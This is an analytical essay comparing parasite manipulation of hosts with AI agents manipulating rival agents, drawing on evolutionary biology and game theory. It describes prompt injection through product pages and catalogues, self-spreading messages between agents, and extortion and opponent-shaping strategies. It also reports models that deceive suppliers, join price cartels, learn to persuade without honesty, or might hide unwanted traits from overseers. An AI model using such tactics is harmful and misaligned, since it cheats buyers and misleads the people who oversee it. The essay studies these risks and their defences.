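Sick animals behave oddly, and some of this behaviour will help a parasite by accident. Odd behaviour may also be a defence by the host, as when an infected worker insect leaves the nest and so protects its relatives. In 1995 the parasitologist Robert Poulin proposed four signs that a change in behaviour is an adaptation of the parasite: the change is complex, it fits what the parasite needs, similar changes have evolved independently in other parasites, and it increases the parasite's reproduction or transmission.

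The last of these is the hardest to show. Andersen, Gerritsma and colleagues (2009), in *The Life of a Dead Ant*, tested it by moving ants that had just died of the fungus. They put 16 on the forest floor, where 14 disappeared within a day, and seven in the canopy, where the fungus grew abnormally and never produced a stalk. The fungus grew normally on ants left in place. The researchers conclude that moving the ants probably reduced the fungus's reproduction to zero. The samples were small, and no ants were moved and then returned to their original height, so handling the ants may have contributed to the result. Still, the experiment and the elaborate sequence of behaviour together make a strong case for manipulation.

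The case of *Toxoplasma gondii* is much less clear. This single-celled parasite can live in almost any warm-blooded animal but reproduces sexually only in cats. Laboratory rats normally avoid the smell of cat urine, but infected rats do not, and some are attracted to it. The popular explanation is that the parasite removes the fear so that a cat will eat the rat.

Researchers disagree about whether *Toxoplasma gondii* changes rodents' fear of cats specifically or their fear in general. House, Vyas and Sapolsky (2011), in *Predator Cat Odors Activate Sexual Arousal Pathways in Brains of Toxoplasma gondii-Infected Rats*, report that infection changed rats' response to cats but not to other predators, and did not affect their results on general tests of fear. But Boillat, Hammoudi and colleagues (2020), in *Neuroinflammation-Associated Aspecific Manipulation of Mouse Predator Fear by Toxoplasma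 gondii*, found that infected mice became less cautious about nearly everything. They readily touched an experimenter's hand and approached an anaesthetised rat. When they could choose between several smells, they showed no special interest in the cat's.

The cause is also disputed. In Boillat and colleagues' experiments, behavior changed most in the mice with the most parasite cysts in their brains. Mice infected with a mutant strain that formed few cysts behaved like healthy ones, even though this strain could still release its proteins into the host's cells. This points to inflammation from a heavy infection. However, Ingram, Goodrich and colleagues (2013), in *Mice Infected with Low-Virulence Strains of Toxoplasma gondii Lose Their Innate Aversion*, found that mice remained unafraid of cat urine even after clearing most of the parasites. The basic observations conflict too. Boillat and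 colleagues' infected mice reared up and explored more than healthy ones, while the review *Beyond Latency* describes experiments in which infected mice reared less and took less interest in new places.

In *Behavioral biology of Toxoplasma gondii infection*, Tong, Pavey and colleagues (2021) attribute much of this disagreement to differences between parasite strains and between rats and mice. They also point out that nobody knew whether cats are more likely to eat infected rodents, or which parasite genes change the behaviour. Without evidence that cats are, the most famous example of parasite manipulation does not meet Poulin's test of benefit to the parasite.

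Experiments on agents need similar controls, such as the neutral sentences that Lee and Park tried. Their gloomy sentence passed that test, but it would fail the test of benefit because it also hurt the attacking seller. It is still manipulation, since the target's owner would reject it, but a seller that kept only beneficial tactics would drop it.

### A chick that sounds like a whole brood

Cuckoo chicks are a closer comparison to an agent sending messages than the fungus or *Toxoplasma*, which act from inside the host's body. A common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of another species, such as a reed warbler. The chick hatches, pushes the other eggs or chicks out, and then depends on its foster parents for several weeks. It can influence them only by how it looks and sounds.

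Reed warblers bring more food when they see more open beaks and hear more begging. A cuckoo chick has only one beak, but it calls so fast that it sounds like a whole brood. In 1998 Davies, Kilner and Noble reported that reed warblers brought a cuckoo chick about as much food as they bring four of their own chicks. When the researchers put a blackbird or song thrush chick of similar size in the nest, the parents brought it less food than a cuckoo gets. Playing cuckoo calls through a loudspeaker raised the amount to the cuckoo's level. The chick in the nest was not a cuckoo, so the calls caused the increase.

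Reed warbler parents feed chicks that beg. This rule works well in nearly every nest, and the parents could not drop it without starving their own young. A purchasing agent is in much the same position, because it has to read catalogues and respond to what they contain. The cuckoo chick's call contains nothing that a reed warbler could recognise as foreign. It exaggerates a signal that the parents have good reason to obey, and a seller's agent does the same when it invents other interested customers.

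### Who gets ahead in an arms race

Richard Dawkins gave a general explanation of such cases in *The Extended Phenotype* (1982). A phenotype is the set of observable effects of an organism's genes, normally in its own body. Dawkins argued that it can extend further, to a beaver's dam or the behaviour of another animal. If a gene in the fungus makes ants bite leaves, and the fungus produces more spores as a result, selection favours that gene just as it would favour one for tougher spores. Cloutier (2013), in *Host manipulation by parasites*, quotes a foreword in which Dawkins describes the host's phenotype as bent in a direction "hostile to the host's own genes".

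Hosts evolve too. In a 1979 paper, Dawkins and John Krebs described the result as an arms race, in which an improvement on one side selects for a counter-improvement on the other. The race is between lineages, so it can continue for millions of years even though each individual keeps the traits it was born with. Dawkins and Krebs proposed two reasons why one side may get ahead.

The life-dinner principle is that the side with more to lose is under stronger selection. A fox that loses a race with a rabbit misses only its dinner and can still have cubs, but a rabbit that loses dies and will never breed again, so the principle favours the defender.

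The rare-enemy effect often favours the attacker. A cuckoo's ancestors all fooled a host, whereas many reed warblers descend from birds that never met a cuckoo. Suppose cuckoos visit one nest in a hundred. A habit of throwing out odd-looking eggs would save those nests, but the birds would mistakenly lose two in every hundred of their other broods. The habit would lose almost two broods for each one it saved, so selection would remove it. Hosts can therefore remain easy to fool for a long time, even when being fooled is disastrous.

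The life-dinner principle holds that a rabbit is under more pressure to evolve speed than a fox, because the rabbit runs for its life and the fox only for its dinner. This asymmetry helps defenders less when the competitors are AI agents, since a firm that overpays for chairs survives and the seller loses almost nothing when an attempt fails. The rare-enemy effect seems more relevant. If few sellers cheat, a firm has little reason to accept the delays and refusals of a suspicious purchasing agent. But a developer serving thousands of firms can collect the attacks on all of them, and may see quite often an attack that each firm rarely meets. The effect therefore mainly protects attacks that are aimed at a few targets and attacks that nobody reports.

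In a 1984 chapter on animal signals, Krebs and Dawkins returned to manipulation, arguing that a signal is often better understood as an attempt to influence the receiver than as a report of facts. Receivers in turn evolve to predict the sender from its behaviour, which Krebs and Dawkins called mind-reading. When sender and receiver have conflicting interests, receivers become harder to persuade and signals become loud, repetitive and exaggerated. Both sides do better with quiet signals that take little effort, or "conspiratorial whispers", when their interests coincide. If this applies to agents, overseers should find pressure from a rival's agent easier to notice than coordination between two sellers, who may need only a steady price as a signal.

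### Defences built into brains

Marco Del Giudice argued in *Invisible Designers* (2019) that if parasites have manipulated nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years, some features of brains may be defences against them. He sorted the possible defences into four groups: restricting access to the brain, making manipulation take more resources, making internal signals more complex, and keeping the system working when some signals are false. These are proposals, and it is hard to prove that parasites are the reason brains have these features.

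The problem he describes resembles the one that language models have with instructions and data. Brain cells respond to dopamine whatever its source. Tong and colleagues report that *Toxoplasma* has two genes resembling the mammalian gene for a key enzyme in making dopamine, so the parasite might produce the host's own signal. However, removing at least one of these genes did not stop the change in behaviour, so the parasite may not cause the change this way. The defences also roughly match some that Paul and Nandy tested. Sanitising messages restricts access, a cryptographic signature makes a signal harder to imitate, and limits on each agent's tools contain the damage when a false signal gets through.

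Del Giudice stresses that such defences use energy and slow processing. Seoane and Solé (2019), in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, illustrate the drawbacks of defence with a computer model. Their hosts earn rewards by predicting a string of ones and zeros, and parasites take some of these rewards by predicting the hosts. A host can become harder to predict by acting partly at random, but it then predicts its environment less well. Randomness helped only against moderately strong parasites. Weak parasites died out anyway, and strong ones survived even on a fully random host. When the researchers let populations evolve, hosts became more complex despite the drawbacks, parasites followed, and some arms races ended with the whole population collapsing.

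### How much harm pays

A parasite that harms its host too much may lose it before reaching another. Biologists often express this through R0, the reproduction number at the start of an outbreak, when all other hosts are still uninfected. Suppose hosts die at a natural rate μ, and infection adds a further rate α. An infection then lasts 1/(μ + α) on average. Suppose also that a parasite which exploits its host harder spreads faster, but with diminishing returns, at a rate c√α, where c covers the number of contacts and how easily each one transmits the infection. Multiplying the two gives

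R0 = c√α / (μ + α).

Its slope with respect to α is

c(μ − α) / (2√α (μ + α)²),

which is positive while α is below μ and negative above it. R0 is therefore greatest at α = μ, where it equals c/(2√μ). The best parasite under these assumptions doubles its host's death rate. One that does no harm at all does not spread, because the formula ties spreading to harm.

Selection can favour much more harm at the start of an outbreak, when spreading quickly matters more than the total number of infections each host causes. Infections then grow at the rate c√α − μ − α, which is greatest at α = c²/4. That value of α equals μ times the square of the highest possible R0. The table uses a parasite whose highest possible R0 is 3.

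| Added death rate α | Spread per day, compared with α = μ | Length of infection, compared with a harmless one | R0 | Early growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ/4 | 0.5 times | 80% | 2.4 | 1.75μ |
| μ | 1 | 50% | 3.0 | 4μ |
| 4μ | 2 times | 20% | 2.4 | 7μ |
| 9μ | 3 times | 10% | 1.8 | 8μ |
| 16μ | 4 times | 6% | 1.4 | 7μ |

A strain that killed hosts at nine times their natural death rate would at first spread twice as fast as the strain with the highest R0, but it would lose that advantage once uninfected hosts became scarce.

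Selection also favours more harm when hosts die young from other causes, so the best α for the parasite rises with μ. The same happens when several strains share a host, because a strain that does less harm leaves more resources for its competitors. Selection also favours more harm when the parasite can spread without a living host. The ant fungus is an extreme case, because it has to kill the ant before it can reproduce.

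For self-copying messages between agents, μ could be the rate at which operators routinely wipe their agents' files, and α the extra rate at which they clean an agent because it is behaving strangely. Wiping files four times as often would halve the highest R0, from 3 to 1.5 in the example. The message would still spread, and selection would favour four times as much conspicuous behaviour, because an infected agent's files would soon be wiped anyway. Wiping files more than nine times as often would push R0 below 1 and end the outbreak. Contaminated shared documents would weaken this defence.

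However, nobody has measured the relation between harm and spread in agents, and the square root is only a convenient assumption. Harm and spread are linked in parasites because a parasite makes its offspring from the host's body. Copying a message uses almost none of an agent's resources, so deleting a user's files doesn't help the message spread. Selection should remove such harm if it makes the message easier to notice, which fits the finding by Papadopoulos and colleagues that benign beliefs spread more readily than harmful ones. The formula better suits a different kind of harm, the time an agent spends contacting others when it should be working. More contacts spread the message faster and also make someone more likely to notice the unfinished work.

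Manipulation can also have downsides for the parasite, so more of it is not always better. The paper *Toxoplasma gondii infection enhances the kairomonal valence of rat urine* describes the loss of fear in infected rats as "optimized and not maximized".

### Programs that evolve to defeat each other

Biologists can seldom watch an arms race from the beginning. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) created one between computer programs written by a language model. The name comes from biologist Leigh Van Valen's 1973 Red Queen hypothesis, which holds that species have to keep evolving just to maintain their position, because their competitors and parasites evolve too.

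The programs, called warriors, fight in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more warriors start at random places in a simulated memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction each. A warrior wins by making the others crash. Core War stores code and data in the same memory, so a warrior can write a fatal instruction into a cell that its opponent is about to execute. Prompt injection exploits a similar lack of separation between instructions and data in language models.

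The experiment worked as follows:

1. The researchers started with one warrior, written by a person.
2. GPT-4.1 mini wrote and repeatedly modified new warriors. The software scored each by how long it survived and how few others survived with it.
3. To keep the search from settling on one idea too early, the software sorted warriors by how many parallel processes they started and how much memory they used, and kept the best of each kind.
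4. The best warrior of the round joined the list of opponents, and the next round searched for one that could beat the whole list.

They ran this from 96 different starting warriors, and tested the winners against 317 human-written warriors that had played no part in the training.

Over the rounds, the winners defeated or tied with a growing share of these unfamiliar opponents. A separate experiment shows why it mattered that the opposition kept changing. The researchers evolved one warrior against each of 294 fixed human-written opponents. Between them, the resulting warriors could beat or match 96% of those opponents, but the average warrior could beat or match only 28%, because it had learned to beat just one. One warrior from the arms race defeated 80% of the human-written warriors.

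The winners from separate runs also came to perform more alike, although their code stayed as different as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The effect was weak and appeared only when they combined many runs.

Arms races can also go in circles, as when a new strategy beats the latest opponent but loses to a much older one. In one experiment, training each round against only the previous winner produced many trios in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Training against up to ten earlier winners reduced these cycles by 77%. Developers could likewise benefit from testing their models against old attacks as well as new ones.

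The experiment cannot show that competition makes programs aggressive, because the researchers rewarded warriors for destroying each other. The language model only proposed changes and never fought, and a simple scoring rule chose among its proposals. Each warrior stayed unchanged after its round, so it could not adapt to later attacks the way a host or a software company would. Kumar and colleagues suggest, as a next step, letting many programs evolve at once.

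The experiment suggests that attackers become more general when their targets vary. Jain, Hartmann and Li found that successful attacks on one model often failed on others, possibly because the attackers had practised on a single target. An attacker trained against many models might produce attacks that work more widely.

### What copies itself, and what hosts can do about it

Whether evolutionary theory applies to agents depends on what is being copied. When a mind virus spreads, the text, or the idea in it, survives from one agent to the next, so the text or idea is the parasite and the persuasive agent is a host. For example, an agent may sincerely care about whales, while the text it carries has survived because it makes agents write to each other. Checking that an agent means well will therefore not reveal whether it is spreading something harmful.

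Most of the manipulation in the earlier sections does not involve self-copying text. A hidden instruction in seller A's catalogue does not copy itself after the purchase, but if it brings in orders, seller A will use it again and other sellers may imitate it. Selection then acts on a prompt, a tactic or a version of an agent, which spreads because it earns money for its owner.

New variants also arise differently, because genetic mutations are random with respect to the organism's needs, while an attacker can see why the last attempt failed and write a better one. A language model can do this too, as Kimi K2.5 did in the evolutionary search for mind viruses. Attacks can therefore improve much faster than a fungus does, and in larger steps. But exact copying produces few variants for selection to act on, and free retelling can destroy the message, so a text that spreads without an attacker's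 help can evolve only within a narrow range of copying accuracy.

Defenders have gained at least as much speed. Reed warblers' defences improve only as birds with better habits leave more young. A developer can retrain a model without waiting for the firms that use it to fail, and an operator can add a warning to every agent's instructions on the same day. One such warning, a paragraph long, stopped all the action payloads that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested. Noticing the attack and replacing older models that firms still use take longer.

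Few animals are as alike as copies of one model. In biology, such similarity is dangerous because a parasite adapted to one host can infect all the others. Some biologists think sexual reproduction persists partly because it makes offspring harder for parasites to infect. Ant colonies are the nearest natural comparison, with thousands of close relatives in constant contact. *Disease Dynamics in a Specialized Parasite of Ant Societies* describes how the high risk of infection in colonies has favoured efficient shared defences, such as removing dead ants. Identical agents can likewise share a defence as soon as someone finds it, but until then every copy is open to the same attack.

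Using different models might slow an attack without stopping it. *Evaluating the tradeoffs of a generalist parasitoid fungus, Ophiocordyceps unilateralis* reports that the fungus grew at different rates in different ant species but caused the death grip in all of them.

### Selection or domestication

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, has argued that natural selection will shape AI systems whatever their developers intend. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more successors than others, and that successors resemble their predecessors. AI systems meet all three conditions. He argues that companies and governments under competitive pressure will adopt the most effective agents, and that these will tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints. Because selection usually produces selfish organisms, he expects it to produce selfish AI.

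Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet them too, and breeders have made many breeds gentle and obedient by preventing aggressive animals from reproducing. They argue that the result depends on who controls reproduction. People decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not arise from GPT-4 competing in the wild. As long as people decide which systems to build, keep and release, AI development is closer to domestication than to wild evolution.

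Boudry and Friederich also deny that market competition necessarily undermines safety. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers, regulators and courts punish accidents. The comparison has limits, some of which they discuss. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, while AI systems have far more uses and their workings are opaque. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders did not understand genes either. But that ignorance had consequences, such as the potato varieties they mention that unexpectedly proved poisonous.

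Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark about breeding that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". An AI system that understood how people were selecting it might hide the traits they wanted to remove. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system would hide selfish aims only if it already had them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair objection to Hendrycks's evolutionary argument, but it is less reassuring about safety, because if selfish aims arose for some other reason, concealment could still protect them from selection.

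The simulated vending games give domestication some support. Claude Opus 5 joined price cartels and its successor refused to, so the effect of a single change of version was the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. But the successor still deceived suppliers.

For agents with rival owners, the most important part of Boudry and Friederich's argument is their caveat that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since people have also bred dogs to fight and may design AI systems to kill. A seller wants an agent that is loyal to the seller. If an agent that misleads buyers brings in more orders, the seller, who remains in full control, has a reason to keep it and copy its instructions. The outcome then depends on whether manipulation is profitable and whether developers, customers and courts punish it.

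Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that wild selection would return if AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision and compete for money and computing time, and they consider this a grave danger. They compare such systems to domestic animals that have gone feral. Self-copying messages already fit a small part of this description, because no one has to approve each new copy, but so far they have spread mainly in experiments, on agents whose files the operators can still erase.

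## When exploiting a rival's agent pays

Suppose sellers A and B offer similar chairs, and a buyer's agent divides a year's orders between them. Each seller can describe its chairs honestly or plant text that biases the agent. The table gives hypothetical profits, in thousands of dollars.

| | B is honest | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | A 5, B 5 | A 1, B 8 |
| A manipulates | A 8, B 1 | A 3, B 3 |

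If B is honest, A earns 8 by manipulating and 5 by being honest. If B manipulates, A earns 3 by manipulating and 1 by being honest. The same is true for B, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent earns more by manipulating, whatever the other does, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 5 by being honest.

Now suppose the buying firm installs a filter that cuts a lone manipulator's profit to 4 and leaves its honest rival with 5. Two manipulators still get 3 each. Seller A then earns 5 by being honest, whatever B does. Manipulating would earn A 4 if B is honest and 3 if B also manipulates, so honesty is now the better choice.

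The filter doesn't have to be very good to achieve this. These numbers fit a filter that catches half of all attempts, if a seller that gets caught loses all its business to its rival. The manipulator earns 8 half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 4, while the honest seller earns 1 or 9, for an average of 5. If the filter catches a share f of attempts, a lone manipulator earns 8(1 − f) on average, which is less than 5 once f is above 3/8.

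The penalty matters more than the catch rate. Suppose the filter only deletes the planted text and lets the seller compete as if it had been honest. A lone manipulator then earns

8(1 − f) + 5f = 8 − 3f,

which is more than 5 for any filter that is less than perfect. Even if the filter catches 99% of attempts, manipulation pays as long as it costs the seller less than 0.03. An agent that recognises an injected instruction, ignores it and goes on comparing chairs is a filter of this kind.

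The honest seller also needs protection. If the filter cut a lone manipulator's payoff to 4 but left its honest rival with 1, each seller would do best by doing whatever the other did. A seller would then choose honesty only if it thought the chance of its rival manipulating was below one third.

### Competing for an AI's recommendation

*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) reports much the same structure in real products. The researchers made web pages for invented cameras, planted text in some of them, and asked Microsoft's AI search engine, Bing Copilot, for a recommendation. When neither of two comparable cameras had planted text, Bing always recommended both. When one did, Bing recommended it 2.5 times as often as the other. A camera can appear in at most 100% of answers, so the one without planted text must have fallen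 to 40% or less, and the attacker gained only by making its rival appear less often.

Planted text also raised the invented cameras' recommendation rate from 34% to 59%, about level with the 58% for cameras from known brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm. In a separate test, models chose between plug-ins, which are outside tools a model can use. A manipulated description made models up to 7.2 times as likely to choose that plug-in as a comparable competitor.

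The experiment closest to the payoff table had four competing products and varied how many of them used planted text. An honest seller could get more recommendations by joining in, no matter how many rivals were already doing it. But when several sellers did it, they all got fewer recommendations than if nobody had. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after encountering several attacks, so honest sellers lost recommendations too and the customer got no answer.

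These results support the order of the payoffs in the table but not their size, because the researchers measured recommendations rather than profits. The researchers also decided which products would attack, so the experiment does not show what real sellers would choose. The systems tested date from early 2024, and newer models are better at ignoring injected instructions. Most of the queries named the researchers' own website, although text planted on their laboratory's GitHub page also misled more general searches.

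Some attacks worked without an injected instruction. Mild praise in a plug-in's description had no effect, but wildly exaggerated claims did. Text that closely matched the user's request was also more persuasive. Nestaas and colleagues point out that such matching is hard to separate from ordinary search engine optimisation, which encourages companies to write pages that match what people search for.

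Penalties have a problem too, because the planted text doesn't have to be on the seller's own page. In one test, text on one website got Bing to cite a different news site and ignore that site's competitors. This worked at most 25% of the time, compared with 95–100% for direct attacks, but in 80% of the successful cases Bing's answer didn't mention the page with the text. A seller could therefore deny responsibility. It could also plant text in favour of its rival, hoping the buyer's filter would exclude the rival, which Nestaas and colleagues mention as a possibility in conventional search.

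### What companies already try

Some companies have begun to plant such text. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported finding hidden instructions behind website buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. Clicking the button sends the visitor's AI assistant a prompt to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries.

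These figures are counts of attempts, so they show that companies think the tactic is worth trying, but not that it increases sales. If an attempt costs k and a success brings in an extra g, the tactic is profitable when its chance of success is above k/g, as long as nobody punishes failures. Free tools keep k close to zero, so the tactic may not have to work often. A success could also be worth more than one order, because an instruction in the assistant's memory may influence later purchases. Schneier on Security's *Manipulating AI Summarization Features* (2026) repeats Microsoft's warning that the bias could extend to advice on health, finance and security without the user knowing.

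### A market with agents on both sides

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market in which AI agents represent both customers and businesses. A customer's agent searches for restaurants or contractors, exchanges messages with their agents, receives proposals and pays for one. The researchers calculate the customer's benefit as

U = V × F − P,

where P is the price and V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, set at twice the average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer whose agent buys from the wrong business therefore loses the full price.

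The researchers tested five ways for a business to manipulate customers' agents through its description: false awards and certificates, invented reviews and customer numbers, scare stories about competitors, a simple prompt injection, and a stronger injection that posed as an emergency warning. The results depended heavily on which model ran the customer's agent.

| Model of the customer's agent | Effect of manipulation |
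|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Almost none from any tactic |
| GPT-4.1 | Little from most tactics |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little from most tactics, but some from the stronger injection in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Injections often drew all payments to the manipulator, and other tactics also raised its payments |
| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | The same, with false awards and invented popularity especially effective |

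A seller that doesn't know which model a buyer uses has to consider what share of buyers have agents that resist manipulation. In the payoff example, f can also stand for this share. If the resistant agents refuse to deal with a manipulator, manipulation stops paying once they make up more than 3/8 of the market. If they only ignore the false claims, manipulation pays as long as any buyers have agents that don't resist. With the resistant models, payments to the manipulator stayed fairly stable across most tactics, which suggests that these agents ignored the claims without punishing the business.

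Sellers could exploit even the resistant models without lying, because every model tested strongly preferred the first proposal it received. First proposals won 60–100% of the time, while third proposals rarely won. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal under some conditions. The least biased result came from GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where first proposals won 60% of the time and third proposals 13%. A business could therefore gain more from replying quickly than from improving its offer. No customer would object to a quick reply, so it isn't manipulation, but the customer still loses if a better offer arrives a moment later.

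When Bansal and colleagues gave customers' agents 100 search results instead of three, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers suspect that with more results, the early proposals came from less suitable businesses. The agents in the experiment did not learn from past purchases, so a business could cheat a customer without losing that customer's trust. In a real market, repeat customers might make manipulation less profitable.

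### Training an agent on price alone

The businesses in that market used tactics the researchers had written for them. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, instead let a buyer's agent discover its own. They trained a model with 30 billion parameters to haggle over 802 real products with a seller's agent. If B is the buyer's budget, C the seller's cost and P the agreed price, the reward for a deal is

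R = (B − P) / |B − C|.

If the buyer's budget is 50 dollars and the seller's cost is 30, the buyer's agent earns a reward of 0.75 for agreeing on a price of 35. It earns 0 if the agents fail to agree and −1 if it offers more than the budget. A program stopped the seller's agent from selling below cost.

Before training, the buyer's agent opened with offers close to its full budget, which revealed roughly how much it could spend. In the first 12 training steps it learned to open much lower, but its offers then became so low that many negotiations failed. From about step 20 it learned to support low offers with persuasive arguments, and its results recovered. The trained agent got better prices than models more than ten times its size.

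The agent learned to persuade without being told to, because persuasion lowered the price and the reward had no term for honesty. A false argument that saved five dollars earned the same reward as a true one that did. Firms that train their agents this way may get manipulation without asking for it, unless they also check what the agents say.

A plain instruction to maximise profit can have a similar effect. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents wrote programs to play repeated games for them, and each could read its opponent's program. Agents told to use deception attempted exploitation most often, but agents told only to maximise their score also tried to exploit opponents when they saw an opportunity, while defending themselves against exploitation.

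### Extorting an agent that maximises its own payoff

A rival can exploit an agent even if the agent has no false beliefs and pursues its own payoff perfectly. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, proved this for a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat indefinitely. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

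The extorter chooses its move at random, with a chance of cooperating that depends only on the last round:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Press and Dyson show that these probabilities force the long-run average scores of the extorter (s_X) and its opponent (s_Y) to satisfy

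s_X − 1 = 3(s_Y − 1),

whatever the opponent does. The number 3 is the extortion factor. For every point the opponent gains above the 1 it would get from mutual defection, the extorter gains three.

The result is easy to check for an opponent that always cooperates. Let c be the share of rounds in which the extorter also cooperates. In the long run, c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c), which gives c = 7/11. The opponent gets 3 when the extorter cooperates and 0 when it defects, an average of 21/11, or about 1.91. The extorter gets 3 when it cooperates and 5 when it defects, an average of 41/11, or about 3.73.

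The victim would score only 1 by always defecting, so an agent that maximizes only its own score will learn to cooperate fully. Each increase in its score raises the extorter's by three times as much. When sellers compete on price, cooperating means keeping prices high. The extorter undercuts its rival often enough to take most of the profit, but seldom enough that the rival still earns more than it would in a price war.

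Greed has a limit, as Press and Dyson's formulas for other factors show.

| Extortion factor | Extorter's best score | Victim's score | Victim's gain over mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 | 0.31 |

The higher the factor, the less reason the victim has to cooperate. The victim's only real alternative is to defect. At a factor of 3, defecting lowers the victim's payoff by 0.91 per round and the extorter's by 2.73, so it can pressure an extorter that is able to change its strategy. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and no longer reconsiders it, defecting only hurts them both.

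Two extorters with a factor of 3 do badly against each other. Each forces its own gain above 1 to be three times the other's. Both conditions can hold only if both gains are zero, so each extorter gets 1.

### How language models respond to extortion

In *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026), five small open models played 30-round games against extortionate and generous strategies. Two models with ordinary instruction-following training, from the Llama and Gemma families, cooperated about as much with extorters as with generous partners. The Llama model was more likely to cooperate after its opponent had betrayed it than after both had cooperated, which makes it especially easy to exploit.

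The three reasoning models mostly resisted extortion by ceasing to cooperate, and both players ended with scores near 1. The models' written reasoning often suggests that they were maximizing their payoff in the current round rather than refusing to be extorted. Qwen3-8B calculated that if its opponent cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 4p + 1 in the current round and cooperating earns only 3p. That is correct for one round but ignores the effect on later ones, and the same reasoning would also end cooperation with a fair partner.

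Qwen3-8B became much better at telling partners apart when given a one-sentence reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The gap between its cooperation rates with generous partners and with extorters rose from 53 to 80 percentage points, and it still quickly stopped cooperating with extorters. The reminder did not help the instruction-tuned model that also received it.

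A model can also become more inclined to exploit a partner it expects to cooperate. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) follows a model's beliefs sentence by sentence as it reasons. In a game against an opponent that always cooperated, the model's inclination to defect rose sharply once it had worked out the opponent's strategy. Jung and colleagues saw a hint of the same effect in single-round games. When nobody would record their choice, the reasoning models sometimes defected more against a partner with a perfect reputation than against one with a slightly lower score. Telling these models that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for the instruction-tuned models.

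### Why extortion rarely takes over a population

Extortion works best when it is rare. Suppose a share x of a large population of players that always cooperate become extorters with a factor of 3. An extorter earns 1 against another extorter and 3.73 against a cooperator, while a cooperator earns 1.91 against an extorter and 3 against another cooperator. Extorters earn more than cooperators on average until x reaches 4/9, when everyone earns about 2.52, less than the 3 they all earned before.

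Less trusting players can push the extorters out. Tit for tat starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's last move. It and an extorter each score 1 when they meet, while two tit for tat players each score 3. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied populations in which players copy successful strategies and new ones keep appearing. They found that generous strategies replace extortion except in very small populations.

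A generous player fully cooperates with anyone who does the same. If its opponent defects, both lose compared with full cooperation, and the generous player loses more. It can still hold its place in a population of N players if its opponent's loss is at least

(N + 1) / (2N − 1)

times its own. This condition assumes that differences in payoff have only a weak effect on which strategies spread. With 100 players, the opponent has to lose just over half as much as the generous player, so mild punishment is enough. With three players it has to lose 80% as much. With two, the fraction is 1, and no generous strategy qualifies.

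The exception for very small populations matters in commerce because many markets have only a few sellers. An extorter never scores less than its opponent, so in a market of two no other agent can look more successful. Owners who copy the agent that beats its rival, rather than the one that earns the most, would copy the extorter.

Extorters also do better if they seldom meet each other. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) finds that extortion cannot be the end point of evolution within a single population but can let a host species exploit the organisms living inside it. Hosts play the game against these organisms, not against other hosts. Similarly, sellers' agents negotiate with buyers' agents and seldom with one another. Extorters could also try to recognise each other and treat each other better, but *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies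 demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012) argues that the advantage would not last, because opponents would evolve to counter the recognition.

People do not always resist extortion either. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which extortionate programs earned more than generous ones when the games were long and the human players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs scored higher than they would have from mutual cooperation. The players may have decided that punishing a computer would not change how it played. A firm's purchasing agent could reach the same conclusion about a seller's agent with a fixed strategy.

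### Shaping what an opponent learns

Press and Dyson's victim always gets at least as much as it would from mutual defection. An attacker can do more damage to an opponent that is still learning. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) trained two copies of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on several repeated games. One copy, the learner, updated itself after each block of 20 rounds to increase its own score. The other, the shaper, saw a running count of past outcomes and updated itself only after five blocks. The shaper's training therefore rewarded moves that changed the learner's later behaviour in the shaper's favour.

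In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners ended up defecting and earned 1 each. When a learner played against a shaper, the learner averaged 0.10 and the shaper averaged 3.96, close to the maximum in this version of the game. Early in training, the shaper cooperated often. It then cut back sharply, held steady at a level that kept the learner cooperating, and finally cooperated even less. The learner could have earned more by defecting every time, but its training had led it away from that option. Giving an ordinary learner a fuller record of past moves did not produce the same effect.

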